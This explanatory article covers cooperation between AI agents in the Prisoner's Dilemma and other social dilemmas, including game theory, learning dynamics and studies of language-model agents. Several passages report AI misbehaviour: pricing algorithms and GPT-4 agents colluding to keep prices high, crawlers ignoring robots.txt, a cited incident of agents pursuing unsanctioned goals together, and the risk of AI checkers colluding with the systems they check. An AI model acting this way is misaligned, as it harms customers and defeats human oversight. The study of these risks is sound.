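# Training AI systems to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and other social dilemmas

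## The Prisoner's Dilemma and what repetition changes

A social dilemma arises when each party gains by acting selfishly, but all end up worse off if everyone does so than if everyone had cooperated. Fishing fleets that share a stock face one, as do lakeside residents who want to use fertiliser but also want a clean lake. AI agents that act for different people or firms can face one too. Researchers want to train agents that reach the cooperative outcome without being exploited by agents that don't cooperate. They rely on a small body of game theory, most of it built around a two-player game called the Prisoner's Dilemma.

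Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the game in 1950 and persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits the story about prisoners to Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with the promise of early parole, and if both stay silent, both get a token sentence on a minor charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do.

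### A single round

The game can be written as a table of payoffs, with staying silent labeled "cooperate" and confessing labeled "defect". The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters. T = 5 is the temptation, which a lone defector earns; R = 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation; P = 1 is the punishment for mutual defection; and S = 0 is the "sucker's payoff", which a lone cooperator earns. Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these values in his well-known computer tournaments of the game.

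If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Player 1 does better by defecting in both cases, so defection is a dominant move, and the same reasoning holds for player 2. Neither player has to predict the other's move or know the other's payoffs. Yet if both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

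Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing theirs alone. If both players defect, a player who switches to cooperation lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection raises their payoff from 3 to 5.

Most writers also require that 2R > T + S when the same players repeat the game. Otherwise, two players could do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. The standard numbers meet this condition (6 > 5). Taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5 per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation, so the pair does best by cooperating every round.

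The Prisoner's Dilemma is a non-zero-sum game, since the pair earns 6 in total if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. In a zero-sum game such as chess, whatever one side wins the other loses, so no outcome is better for both players than another and they have nothing to cooperate about. The difference matters for training. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, note that developers of game-playing AI have used self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, mostly for zero-sum games and games of pure coordination. They show that self-play, applied naively to a social dilemma, does not produce agents that can solve it.

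### More than two players

The usual many-player version is the public goods game. Each of n players holds one token and either puts it into a common pool (cooperates) or keeps it (defects). The organiser multiplies the pool by a factor r and divides the result equally among all n players, including those who put nothing in. If k players contribute, then, in the form that Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, use, the payoffs are:

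- for a contributor: rk/n
- for a player who keeps the token: 1 + rk/n

A player who contributes one token gets back r/n of a token from that contribution, which is a net loss when r < n, whatever the others do. Each player ends with r tokens if everyone contributes and 1 token if nobody does, so full contribution is better for everyone than none when r > 1. The game is therefore a dilemma exactly when 1 < r < n, and full defection is then the only Nash equilibrium of a single round.

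With four players and r = 2, everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if all defect. A lone defector among three contributors gets 2.5 and leaves them with 1.5 each. If r were 5, each player would gain by contributing whatever the others did, so there would be no dilemma. There would be none at r = 0.8 either, because contributing would reduce the group's total payoff. With n = 2 and r = 1.5, the formulas give T = 1.75, R = 1.5, P = 1 and S = 0.75, which is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

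Larger groups make cooperation harder in two ways. For a fixed r, the personal return r/n shrinks as the group grows. With r = 2, a player who contributes one token loses half a token on net in a group of four and 0.98 of a token in a group of a hundred. Retaliation also becomes less targeted, because a player who withholds a token to punish one free rider hurts every contributor as well.

*Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) uses a looser definition of a social dilemma. Players must prefer that others cooperate, defectors must earn more than cooperators in any mixed group, and the group must do better under full cooperation than under full defection. This definition also includes games like the stag hunt, where a player does best by cooperating if their partner cooperates. Such games are easier than the Prisoner's Dilemma because cooperation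 is an equilibrium of a single round.

### Repetition

Flood and Dresher's two subjects cooperated often, which seemed to be evidence against the idea of Nash equilibrium. John Nash disagreed. In comments that the final RAND report printed as a footnote, he pointed out that a hundred-round game is different from a single round, and that a game with no fixed end is different from both. In the repeated game, called the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, players can make each move depend on earlier ones.

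Let δ (delta) be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the current one. The expected length of the game is then 1/(1 − δ) rounds. The same mathematics covers a game that never ends but in which players value each round a little less than the one before.

The harshest way to enforce cooperation is a strategy that Nash described in those comments and that now goes by the name of grim trigger: cooperate until the co-player defects, then defect for ever. Against it a player has two serious options. One is to cooperate throughout, which earns

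R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

The other is to defect now, collect T once, and then live with mutual defection:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

At δ = 1/2 the game lasts two rounds on average, and cooperation and defection are both worth 6. At δ = 0.9 cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. The formula also shows that when the temptation to defect is bigger, cooperation requires a longer expected future.

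Tit-for-tat punishes more mildly. It cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. A player can therefore defect once, accept one round of punishment while cooperating, and return to mutual cooperation. Only two rounds differ from steady cooperation, so the comparison is R + δR against T + δS, and the defection does not pay when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

Permanent defection yields the same payoffs against tit-for-tat as against grim trigger, so δ ≥ 1/2 is enough to deter it. Deterring a single defection against tit-for-tat requires δ ≥ 2/3. Between these thresholds, grim trigger sustains cooperation but tit-for-tat does not. At δ = 0.6, for example, a single defection against tit-for-tat yields a discounted payoff of 5 over the two rounds it affects, compared with 4.8 for cooperating. Against grim trigger, cooperating yields 7.5 in total and defecting yields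 6.5.

Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident. If the other retaliates, as tit-for-tat prescribes, the two take turns defecting, and the retaliator earns 5/(1 − δ²). Letting the accident pass would earn that player 3/(1 − δ), which is more whenever δ is above 2/3. So in games long enough for tit-for-tat to deter defection, carrying out the punishment is a mistake. Tit-for-tat is therefore not subgame perfect, meaning that the two players' strategies are best replies to each other as play actually unfolds, but not after every history that could arise. Lerer and Peysakhovich's stronger claim, that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium because the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate, seems too strong. Constant cooperation earns exactly the same against tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat does, and a Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player could earn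 more by switching strategies.

### A known last round

All of this depends on the players never being sure that a round is the last. Suppose both know the game will last 100 rounds. In round 100 there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect, as they would in a single game. In round 99 both can foresee that they will defect in round 100 whatever they do now, so they defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to the first round. This argument is called backward induction, and it applies to any known, finite number of rounds.

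The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it implausible that a known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough for backward induction to rule out cooperation. A shopkeeper and a customer can be certain that they will conduct no more than a trillion transactions, which seems to imply that they should cheat each other from the start. But according to the encyclopedia, the induction needs a definite place to begin. Both parties would have to calculate the exact day on which future transactions become too unlikely to matter, and each would have to know that the other had made the same calculation.

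Contrary to what backward induction predicts, people in long games of fixed length play much as they do in open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds. The usual explanation is that the prediction rests on assumptions that are too strong. Each player must be rational, know that the other is, know that the other knows it, and go on believing it even after watching the other cooperate fifty times in a row. In 1982 the economist David Kreps and colleagues showed that a small change to these assumptions can allow cooperation. If a player thinks there is some chance that the co-player is simply following tit-for-tat, there are equilibria in which both defect only near the end, although these relaxed models have plenty of uncooperative equilibria too. In experiments with AI agents, telling the agents that there will be ten rounds still sets them a different problem from ending the game at random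 after ten rounds on average.

### Many equilibria

The thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 are low. An expected game of two or three rounds is enough to make cooperation stable. But repetition also makes many other outcomes stable, so it doesn't guarantee that the players will cooperate.

This is the content of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Roughly: if the future matters enough to the players, then any average payoffs the game can produce can be the result of an equilibrium, provided each player gets more than they could secure against the worst the others might do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that floor is P = 1. The proof idea is the one behind grim trigger. The players follow some agreed pattern, and any departure from it sets off permanent defection. The pattern can be mutual cooperation, at 3 each. It can also be a lopsided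 one in which player 2 always cooperates and player 1 does so only every other round, for averages of 4 and 1.5. Player 2 would put up with that, since the alternative is 1. (Extortion strategies, which come up later in connection with agents that influence each other's learning, work this seam.)

"Always defect", played by both sides, is an equilibrium at every value of δ. Against a co-player who will defect whatever happens, cooperating in any round earns one point less than defecting and doesn't change the co-player's later moves.

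Hilbe and colleagues examined all 65,536 deterministic strategies that respond to the last two rounds of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with a 1% chance that a player makes the opposite of the intended move, and searched for those that form a strict equilibrium with themselves. Eleven of these sustain mutual cooperation. Fifteen lead to mutual defection, including grim trigger, because an error eventually sets it off. Eight alternate between rounds of cooperation and rounds of defection, and the rest can get stuck in either for long stretches.

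A cooperative solution therefore exists in theory, but training may not find it, partly because a worse equilibrium is also available and just as stable. An agent with no memory of past moves cannot reach the cooperative equilibrium, because it cannot reward cooperation it does not remember. Giving it memory makes cooperation possible but leaves the defecting equilibrium in place. Lerer and Peysakhovich show that even in the simplest repeated game, with one round of memory, constant defection can attract learners more strongly than cooperation does.

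### Three tests for a trained agent

Developers need to test a trained agent against more than copies of itself, because an agent that cooperates unconditionally gets a perfect score against its copies but can be exploited by any defector. Several groups have listed what a good strategy must do, and their lists largely agree. Lerer and Peysakhovich want agents that are nice, provokable and forgiving, while Hilbe and colleagues ask for strategies that are mutually cooperative, retaliate against defectors and correct errors. Checking for these properties takes three tests, each with a different co-player.

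An agent should settle into mutual cooperation, and stay there, when its co-player is willing to cooperate. The strategy "always defect" does not meet this requirement.

**It is not exploitable.** A defector should not be able to keep gaining at the agent's expense. Over a hundred rounds against a constant defector, an unconditional cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 500. Tit-for-tat loses only the first round and finishes with 99 to the defector's 104. How strict the test should be is open to dispute. Murase and Baek require that no co-player ever earn more than the agent in the long run. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) studies "partner strategies", which never defect first and make full cooperation the co-player's most profitable course. A strategy that occasionally forgives a defection can meet that standard but fail Murase and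 Baek's.

A tester can measure how well an agent restores cooperation after a lapse by forcing one defection in the middle of a cooperative game and counting the rounds until both sides cooperate again. Grim trigger never recovers. Tit-for-tat recovers if its co-player doesn't retaliate, but two copies of it keep taking turns defecting, and their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5 a round. Faster recovery is not always better, because an unconditional cooperator resumes cooperating at once and can therefore be exploited. An agent has to withhold cooperation long enough to make defection unprofitable and then resume cooperating.

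## Why cooperation between AI systems matters, and when it does harm

Developers build AI agents to act for particular people and firms. Most safety research asks whether a single agent does what its own user wants, a property called alignment. Alignment in this sense doesn't prevent mutual defection in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Defection gives each user a higher payoff whatever the co-player does, so two perfectly aligned agents both defect, and their users get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get from mutual cooperation. A test of either agent alone would find nothing wrong, because each does what its user wants.

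*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough". One of its examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This is a small favour to one user, but if every diner had such an assistant, the restaurants would be fully booked in the morning and half empty at night. People could always have done this by telephone, but few would take the time. Hammond and colleagues point out that many social arrangements work only because there are physical limits on the number of people and how much each can do. They also mention assistants that switch their users between financial products. Moving one person's savings to a better rate is sensible, but if a great many assistants do it at once, a bank could face a run.

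None of this is unique to AI. The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) observes that people acting in good faith also cause traffic jams, bank runs and depleted fisheries. AI might help by finding compromises that people miss or by monitoring agreements. But the selfish incentives that cause a conflict also give each side a reason to use an agent that will win it, so Hammond and colleagues don't expect delegating to AI to produce cooperation by itself.

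### Crawlers and car sales

Crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, already strain some shared resources. In March 2025 they disrupted SourceHut, a site that hosts software source code, which developers of language models want as training data. SourceHut (2025) listed the incident at 168.5 hours. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, the site's founder, DeVault (2025), wrote that for several months he had spent 20% to 100% of his time in any given week holding crawlers off. He said they ignored robots.txt, the file that specifies what automated visitors may fetch, and requested even the pages that take the most computation to generate.

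SourceHut ended that incident by making some visitors' browsers solve a small computing puzzle before a page would load. In June 2026 a network of crawlers got past the site's defences, and SourceHut (2026) switched off many pages to keep the rest running, which made the site worse for ordinary users. *Thank you, AI* (2026) is a developer's account of deciding not to rebuild a personal code server and sending visitors to the large hosting sites instead.

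The incentives resemble those of a public goods game. A crawler that fetches everything gets more data whatever the others do, and its owner pays almost none of the server costs. When enough crawlers behave this way, the site puts up barriers and they all lose access. It's harder to say whether the owners face a true social dilemma, because that depends on how much they value future access. An owner who wants one copy of the code and will never come back loses nothing when the site fails, so the harm falls entirely on other people.

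Agents that negotiate can also lose a deal by bluffing. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $10,000 for a used car and its owner would accept $8,000. If both agents reveal these limits, they settle on $9,000 and each side gains $1,000. Suppose also that if only one agent bluffs, its side gains $1,500 and the other gains $500, but if both bluff, there is no sale. Each side is tempted to bluff, even though both end up worse off if both do it, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The game isn't strictly a Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent facing a bluffer does better to give way and gain $500 than to bluff and gain nothing.

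The seller's agent may also know that the gearbox is failing. Hammond and colleagues cite economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument that a buyer who can't trust the seller's description may refuse to buy even a good car. Making each agent a better advocate for its own side doesn't fix this lack of trust.

### A research agenda and a classification of failures

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research field devoted to such problems, which would aim to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They argued that AI research had mostly tried to make individual systems more intelligent, and should also study how well groups solve the problems they face.

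They name four capabilities that cooperation depends on, and self-driving cars give an example of each:

- **Understanding.** A car has to work out that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have seen it.
- **Communication.** A car that spots debris on the road has to warn the cars behind it.
- **Commitment.** Car A wants to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Car B would make room, but only if A will keep moving and not stay in B's lane. Unless A can make a promise that B can rely on, B has no reason to let it in.
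- **Institutions.** A congestion charge changes every driver's incentives at once.

Commitment bears most directly on the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players could make a binding promise to cooperate on condition that the other did, the dilemma would disappear, whereas even a perfect understanding of the other player doesn't help in a single round.

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' goals coincide. Miscoordination is their term for agents that share a goal but fail to reach it. In one of their experiments, two language models controlled cars that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had learned the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.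 Neither model gained anything from the failure, so a shared convention would have solved the problem.

Stronger models have such problems too. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The task set a target for catching cases and a limit on costs, but no program could meet both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. Coders tended to keep to their own part and leave the safety of the whole program to someone else. The gap was only about one point with a weaker model, Sonnet 4.6, and on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested. Appointing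 one coder as safety lead and giving the team a written safety specification brought the Mythos Preview team back to the single agent's level. The agents all had the same goal, so this was not a social dilemma either.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly as any outcome between agents with different goals that could be improved for some without making others worse off. Mutual defection and the failed car sale are both examples. Collusion is cooperation where people want the agents to compete. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' incentives and could get worse as agents become more capable.

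### When outsiders want the players to defect

Cooperation between the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma may be bad for everyone outside the game. In the story that gave the dilemma its name, the suspects cooperate by staying silent, but the prosecutor wants both to confess. AI developers are sometimes in the prosecutor's position, because several of their safety methods use one AI system to check another and fail if the two cooperate. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes a July 2026 incident in which many AI agents worked together toward unsanctioned goals, and some gave up their own task for the group.

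The best-studied case is pricing. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two sellers of similar products that cost 1 each to make. Customers could buy from either seller or from neither. In a single round, the equilibrium price is about 1.47, while a monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92. If these were the only two prices, the study's demand formula would give the following payoffs per 100 potential customers. The customers' figure is consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay.

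| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both charge 1.92** | 34 | 34 | 33 | 101 |
| **Seller 1 undercuts** | 37 | 12 | 59 | 108 |
| **Both charge 1.47** | 22 | 22 | 72 | 116 |

The sellers face a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 37, R = 34, P = 22 and S = 12, where cooperating means charging the high price. Customers do best when both sellers defect. When both switch from low prices to high ones, each seller earns 12 more and the customers lose 39.

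Each seller in the study chose among 15 prices using Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method. The algorithm keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation, defined as the pair of prices from the previous round. The table covers 225 situations and has 3,375 entries. After each round, the algorithm adjusts the entry it just used towards the profit it earned plus the discounted value of the best entry for the new situation. It starts by picking prices at random and increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate. The algorithms were not instructed to collude, had no information about demand and could communicate only through their prices.

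Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and generally stopped a session once neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured profit on a scale from 0% (the single-round equilibrium) to 100% (monopoly). Average profits were between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. In the setting they examined most closely, profits averaged 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

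High prices alone do not prove collusion, since a badly trained algorithm may have missed a chance to gain by undercutting. To test for collusion, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. When the price had been 1.78, for example, the other algorithm responded by cutting its own price by about 13%. Both usually returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the algorithm that made it, typically by 3–4%. Algorithms with no memory, which cannot punish a price cut, earned little more than competitive profits.

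These algorithms sustain cooperation, punish defection and then forgive it. Researchers want these properties in a strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here they keep prices high. At a mid-range setting, the algorithms took about 850,000 rounds on average to learn this behavior, or more than 2,000 years at one price change a day, though prices began to rise much earlier. Independent learners in other social dilemmas often end up defecting, so the result doesn't show that collusion is the normal outcome of such training.

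Language models can keep prices above the competitive level without the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in much the same market for 300 rounds. In each round an agent saw its production cost, up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was a computer. In one version of the instructions they stressed that the agent should not undermine profitability, and in the other they pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran each version 21 times. Prices and profits ended up above the competitive level with both versions, and profits came close to the monopoly level with the first.

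The agents' notes help explain why. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues then went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose again. The agent set substantially higher prices. Some of the excess may have been error, since prices in a few runs rose above even the monopoly level, which costs the sellers money too. But the agents also tended to follow a competitor's price cuts and increases for several rounds, as colluding firms would. A 2026 revision of the study found that the results also hold with GPT-5.2, a later model.

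There is also some evidence from real markets. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues, cited by Hammond and colleagues, found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. This is consistent with collusion, but margins don't show how the software would have responded to a price cut, which Calvano and colleagues could test directly. Customers who shop through their own agents may be vulnerable too. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models, cites Affonso (2026), who found that platforms and sellers can separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of shopping agents, without any agreement.

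### Cooperation that spares outsiders

Dafoe and colleagues warned that better cooperators might exclude or collude against others, and that an agent able to make believable promises can also make believable threats. They still hypothesized that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to do good overall. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and if everyone gets better at making threats, the advantages should largely cancel out.

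The pricing game shows that cooperation can do more harm than good when its gains are not widely shared. The harm to customers is more than one and a half times the benefit to the sellers, and the customers are too many and too scattered to bargain for lower prices. Dafoe and colleagues leave open the question of when the benefits of cooperation outweigh the harm to those it excludes.

One reply is to judge cooperation by its effect on everyone, including people outside the game. The high-price arrangement fails this test, with a total of 101 against 116. The test can also distinguish between agreements that look the same to the participants. Fishing fleets that agree to land fewer fish restrict supply and raise prices, just as colluding sellers do. If the stock would otherwise collapse, the agreement benefits even people who buy fish, but the fleets are acting as a cartel if the stock is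 healthy.

To apply the standard, though, someone has to know the state of the stock. The pricing model includes a formula for the customers' loss, but most real dealings have no such formula. People also disagree about who counts as affected, and about how to weigh small losses to many against large gains to a few. The Centre for Human Progress plans to judge the norms that agents settle on against explicit standards of fairness. It suggests contractualism, which ties right and wrong to what the people affected could agree to, as one possible source of those standards. The developer would still have to decide what those people could agree to.

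The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of an online course, suggests that most people and companies would rather have an assistant that protects their interests than one that always puts the common good first. A developer that sells the second kind may lose business to one that doesn't, so developers face a social dilemma too.

Another reply is to train agents to cooperate selectively. An agent would keep its agreements and restrain its use of shared resources, but would refuse to cooperate where competition protects outsiders, as in setting prices or checking another AI system's work. This would be easier for the agent than adding up everyone's gains and losses, because it could follow rules for known kinds of situation. But it would still have to recognise which kind of situation it is in. The sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment never received an offer to collude.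 They looked at past prices and reasoned that a price war would be bad for profits, as a prudent human manager might, so a rule against making agreements with competitors would not have stopped them.

Developers could instead remove abilities that agents use to collude. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms set nearly competitive prices when they had no memory, but agents without memory can't sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma either. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether some abilities favour cooperation over coercion, and suggest that contracts binding several parties might do so more than unilateral commitments. Favouring such contracts could help against threats, but it wouldn't prevent collusion, since sellers could use them to form a cartel and keep prices high.

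## Why ordinary reinforcement learning ends in mutual defection

The pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied learned to cooperate without being told to, but most learning agents in a social dilemma learn to defect. Developers usually train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought more reward than usual. In the simplest version with several agents, called independent learning, each agent trains on its own reward and treats the others as a fixed part of its environment.

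### One step of learning

Take an agent that cooperates with probability p in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. One step of independent learning goes like this:

1. The agent plays a batch of games and picks its move in each at random, cooperating with probability p.
2. It records its own payoff from each game and ignores the co-player's.
3. It compares each payoff with the average for the batch.
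4. It raises the probability of moves that did better than average and lowers the probability of moves that did worse.

Over many games these adjustments push p in whichever direction raises the agent's expected payoff. If the co-player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns qR + (1 − q)S on average and defecting earns qT + (1 − q)P. The difference is the gradient, the rate at which the agent's payoff changes as p rises:

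q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P).

Both R − T and S − P are negative in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the gradient is negative for every q. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the gradient is −2q − (1 − q) = −(1 + q). It is −1 against a constant defector and −2 against a constant cooperator, so an agent learns to defect faster when its co-player cooperates more.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives the same expression for an agent that uses Q-learning, as the pricing algorithms did, and plays against a copy of itself. If the agent and its copy each choose their move at random a tenth of the time, cooperating earns the agent 1.95 points less than defecting when the copy prefers to cooperate, and 1.05 points less when the copy prefers to defect.

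Now two agents learn at once. Both start at p = 0.5, where each earns 2.25, and each step moves an agent's p by a tenth of its gradient. After one step, both are at 0.35. Each agent's change would have raised its own payoff to 2.475 if the co-player had stayed at 0.5, but because both moved, each now earns about 1.93. After three more steps, both always defect and earn 1 each.

Self-play doesn't fix this, even when one set of weights controls both players. Raising p in both copies together would change each copy's payoff at a rate of 3 − 2p, which is positive all the way up to full cooperation. But independent learning counts only each move's effect on the payoff of the copy that made it, holding the other copy's behavior fixed, so the rate it uses is −(1 + p).

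### Repetition and a co-player that changes

Repetition makes cooperation an equilibrium, so one might expect learners in a repeated game to find it. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, work out what has to be in place first. In their version of the game, cooperating costs a player c and gives the co-player a larger benefit b, and each player responds only to the other's last move. Let r be the co-player's responsiveness: how much likelier it is to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after the agent defects. In the long run, one extra act of cooperation costs the agent c and brings back r extra acts of cooperation, each worth b. Cooperating more therefore pays only if

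r > c/b.

If the benefit is twice the cost, r has to exceed 0.5. Tit-for-tat has an r of 1. "Always defect", "always cooperate" and a player that tosses a coin all have an r of 0, because none of them responds to what the agent does. Two untrained agents that act more or less at random also have an r of about 0, so each does better by cooperating less.

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners whose initial strategies were spread evenly over all possible strategies, with b equal to 2c. Some learners were highly responsive at first, but the average responsiveness, r, was about zero, and every learner could initially gain by cooperating less, whatever its own strategy. When they all learned at the same rate, they all ended up always defecting.

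Learning co-players also break an assumption behind reinforcement learning. The usual guarantees that an agent will find its best policy require a stationary environment, where the same action in the same situation keeps producing the same spread of results. A co-player that is also learning changes its behaviour, so estimates built up over thousands of games describe how it used to play. The agent causes some of this change. If it defects now, the co-player learns that cooperating with it earns little reward and cooperates less in later games. The agent's resulting loss comes after the update that rewarded the defection, and independent learning can't connect the two.

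In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) ran into both problems. All their Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the opponent's last move. They had much more trouble against another Q-learner. Sandholm and Crites attributed this to the environment changing as the other agent learned, and to that agent having no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation, as tit-for-tat does. Agents did best when they saw a longer history, explored for longer and stored their estimates in a table instead of a neural network.

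Even so, cooperation came slowly. Sandholm and Crites reported mutual cooperation in half of the final rounds after 62.5 million rounds of play, according to *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Vassiliades and Christodoulou, 2010). That paper's own Q-learners with the standard payoffs reached mutual cooperation only 12% of the time after 1,000 rounds. A preliminary 60,000-round test with a different exploration rule also failed.

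### Fighting over apples

In these experiments the agents chose between two moves that the researchers had already labeled "cooperate" and "defect". DeepMind researchers wanted to see what happens when agents have to work out for themselves how to do either. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which two agents move around a small world collecting apples, each worth a reward. An agent can also fire a beam that removes the other agent from the game for a while, but it gets no direct reward for doing so.

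After many thousands of games, agents in a world with plenty of apples mostly left each other alone. When apples were scarce, they learned to shoot each other, because an agent that has removed its rival can collect apples undisturbed.

Agents with larger neural networks, which can carry out more complex strategies, shot more often at every level of scarcity. In a second game, Wolfpack, where cooperating requires close coordination, larger networks cooperated more. Larger networks seem to make the harder behavior easier to learn, whether that is defection or cooperation.

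### Language models

Unlike all these agents, which began with no knowledge of the world, a language model starts with a great deal, including human norms about sharing and fairness. It often cooperates before anyone trains it on a game. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this initial cooperation survives independent learning in three games, each lasting ten rounds.

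The first is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. The instructions label the moves A and B and never name the game, so that a model can't simply recall what it has read about the dilemma.

In the second, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls. An item is worth either 1 or 10 to each agent, and both can see all the values. Each agent states how many of each item it wants, and if their requests exceed the supply, the agents split it in proportion to those requests. The pair does best when each item goes to whoever values it more.

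Trust-and-Split adds private information and communication. Two agents divide ten coins, and each secretly holds rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other, but neither knows at first which of them has the winning hand. Each agent sends one message, and then both request coins. Both see the hands and requests before the next round, so an agent can respond to a lie. Cooperating means telling the truth and letting the agent with the winning hand take all ten coins.

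If "defect" means requesting everything, the rules of these games imply the following average payoffs per round:

| | Defect against a cooperator (T) | Both cooperate (R) | Both defect (P) | Cooperate against a defector (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disguised Prisoner's Dilemma** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Split No-Comm** | 141.7 | 127.5 | 82.5 | 68.3 |
| **Trust-and-Split** | 52.5 | 50 | 27.5 | 25 |

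All three have the payoff order of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The temptation to defect is small in Trust-and-Split, where an agent with the losing hand gains 5 points by asking for all the coins, while the other agent loses 50.

Piche and colleagues trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, by having each play against itself. They used multi-agent GRPO, a form of independent learning. The model plays a group of games with the same random draws, and the algorithm compares the agent's reward in each game with its average in the others. It then makes the model more likely to produce the text that led to better results.

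Every model ended at the greedy payoff in every game. In the disguised Prisoner's Dilemma, they all started above that level and drifted down to it. In the two bargaining games, the Qwen models earned more for a while and then collapsed, whereas Llama and Gemma started low and went straight to greedy play. The trained agents in Trust-and-Split told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

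Backward induction doesn't seem to explain the defection, even though each game lasted exactly ten rounds. Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on games of fixed and random length, and their remedy, a form of opponent shaping, produced cooperation in most runs of the same ten-round games. Adding older versions of the agent as co-players didn't improve ordinary training. All three runs with these co-players in the disguised Prisoner's Dilemma finished at exactly 1 point a round.

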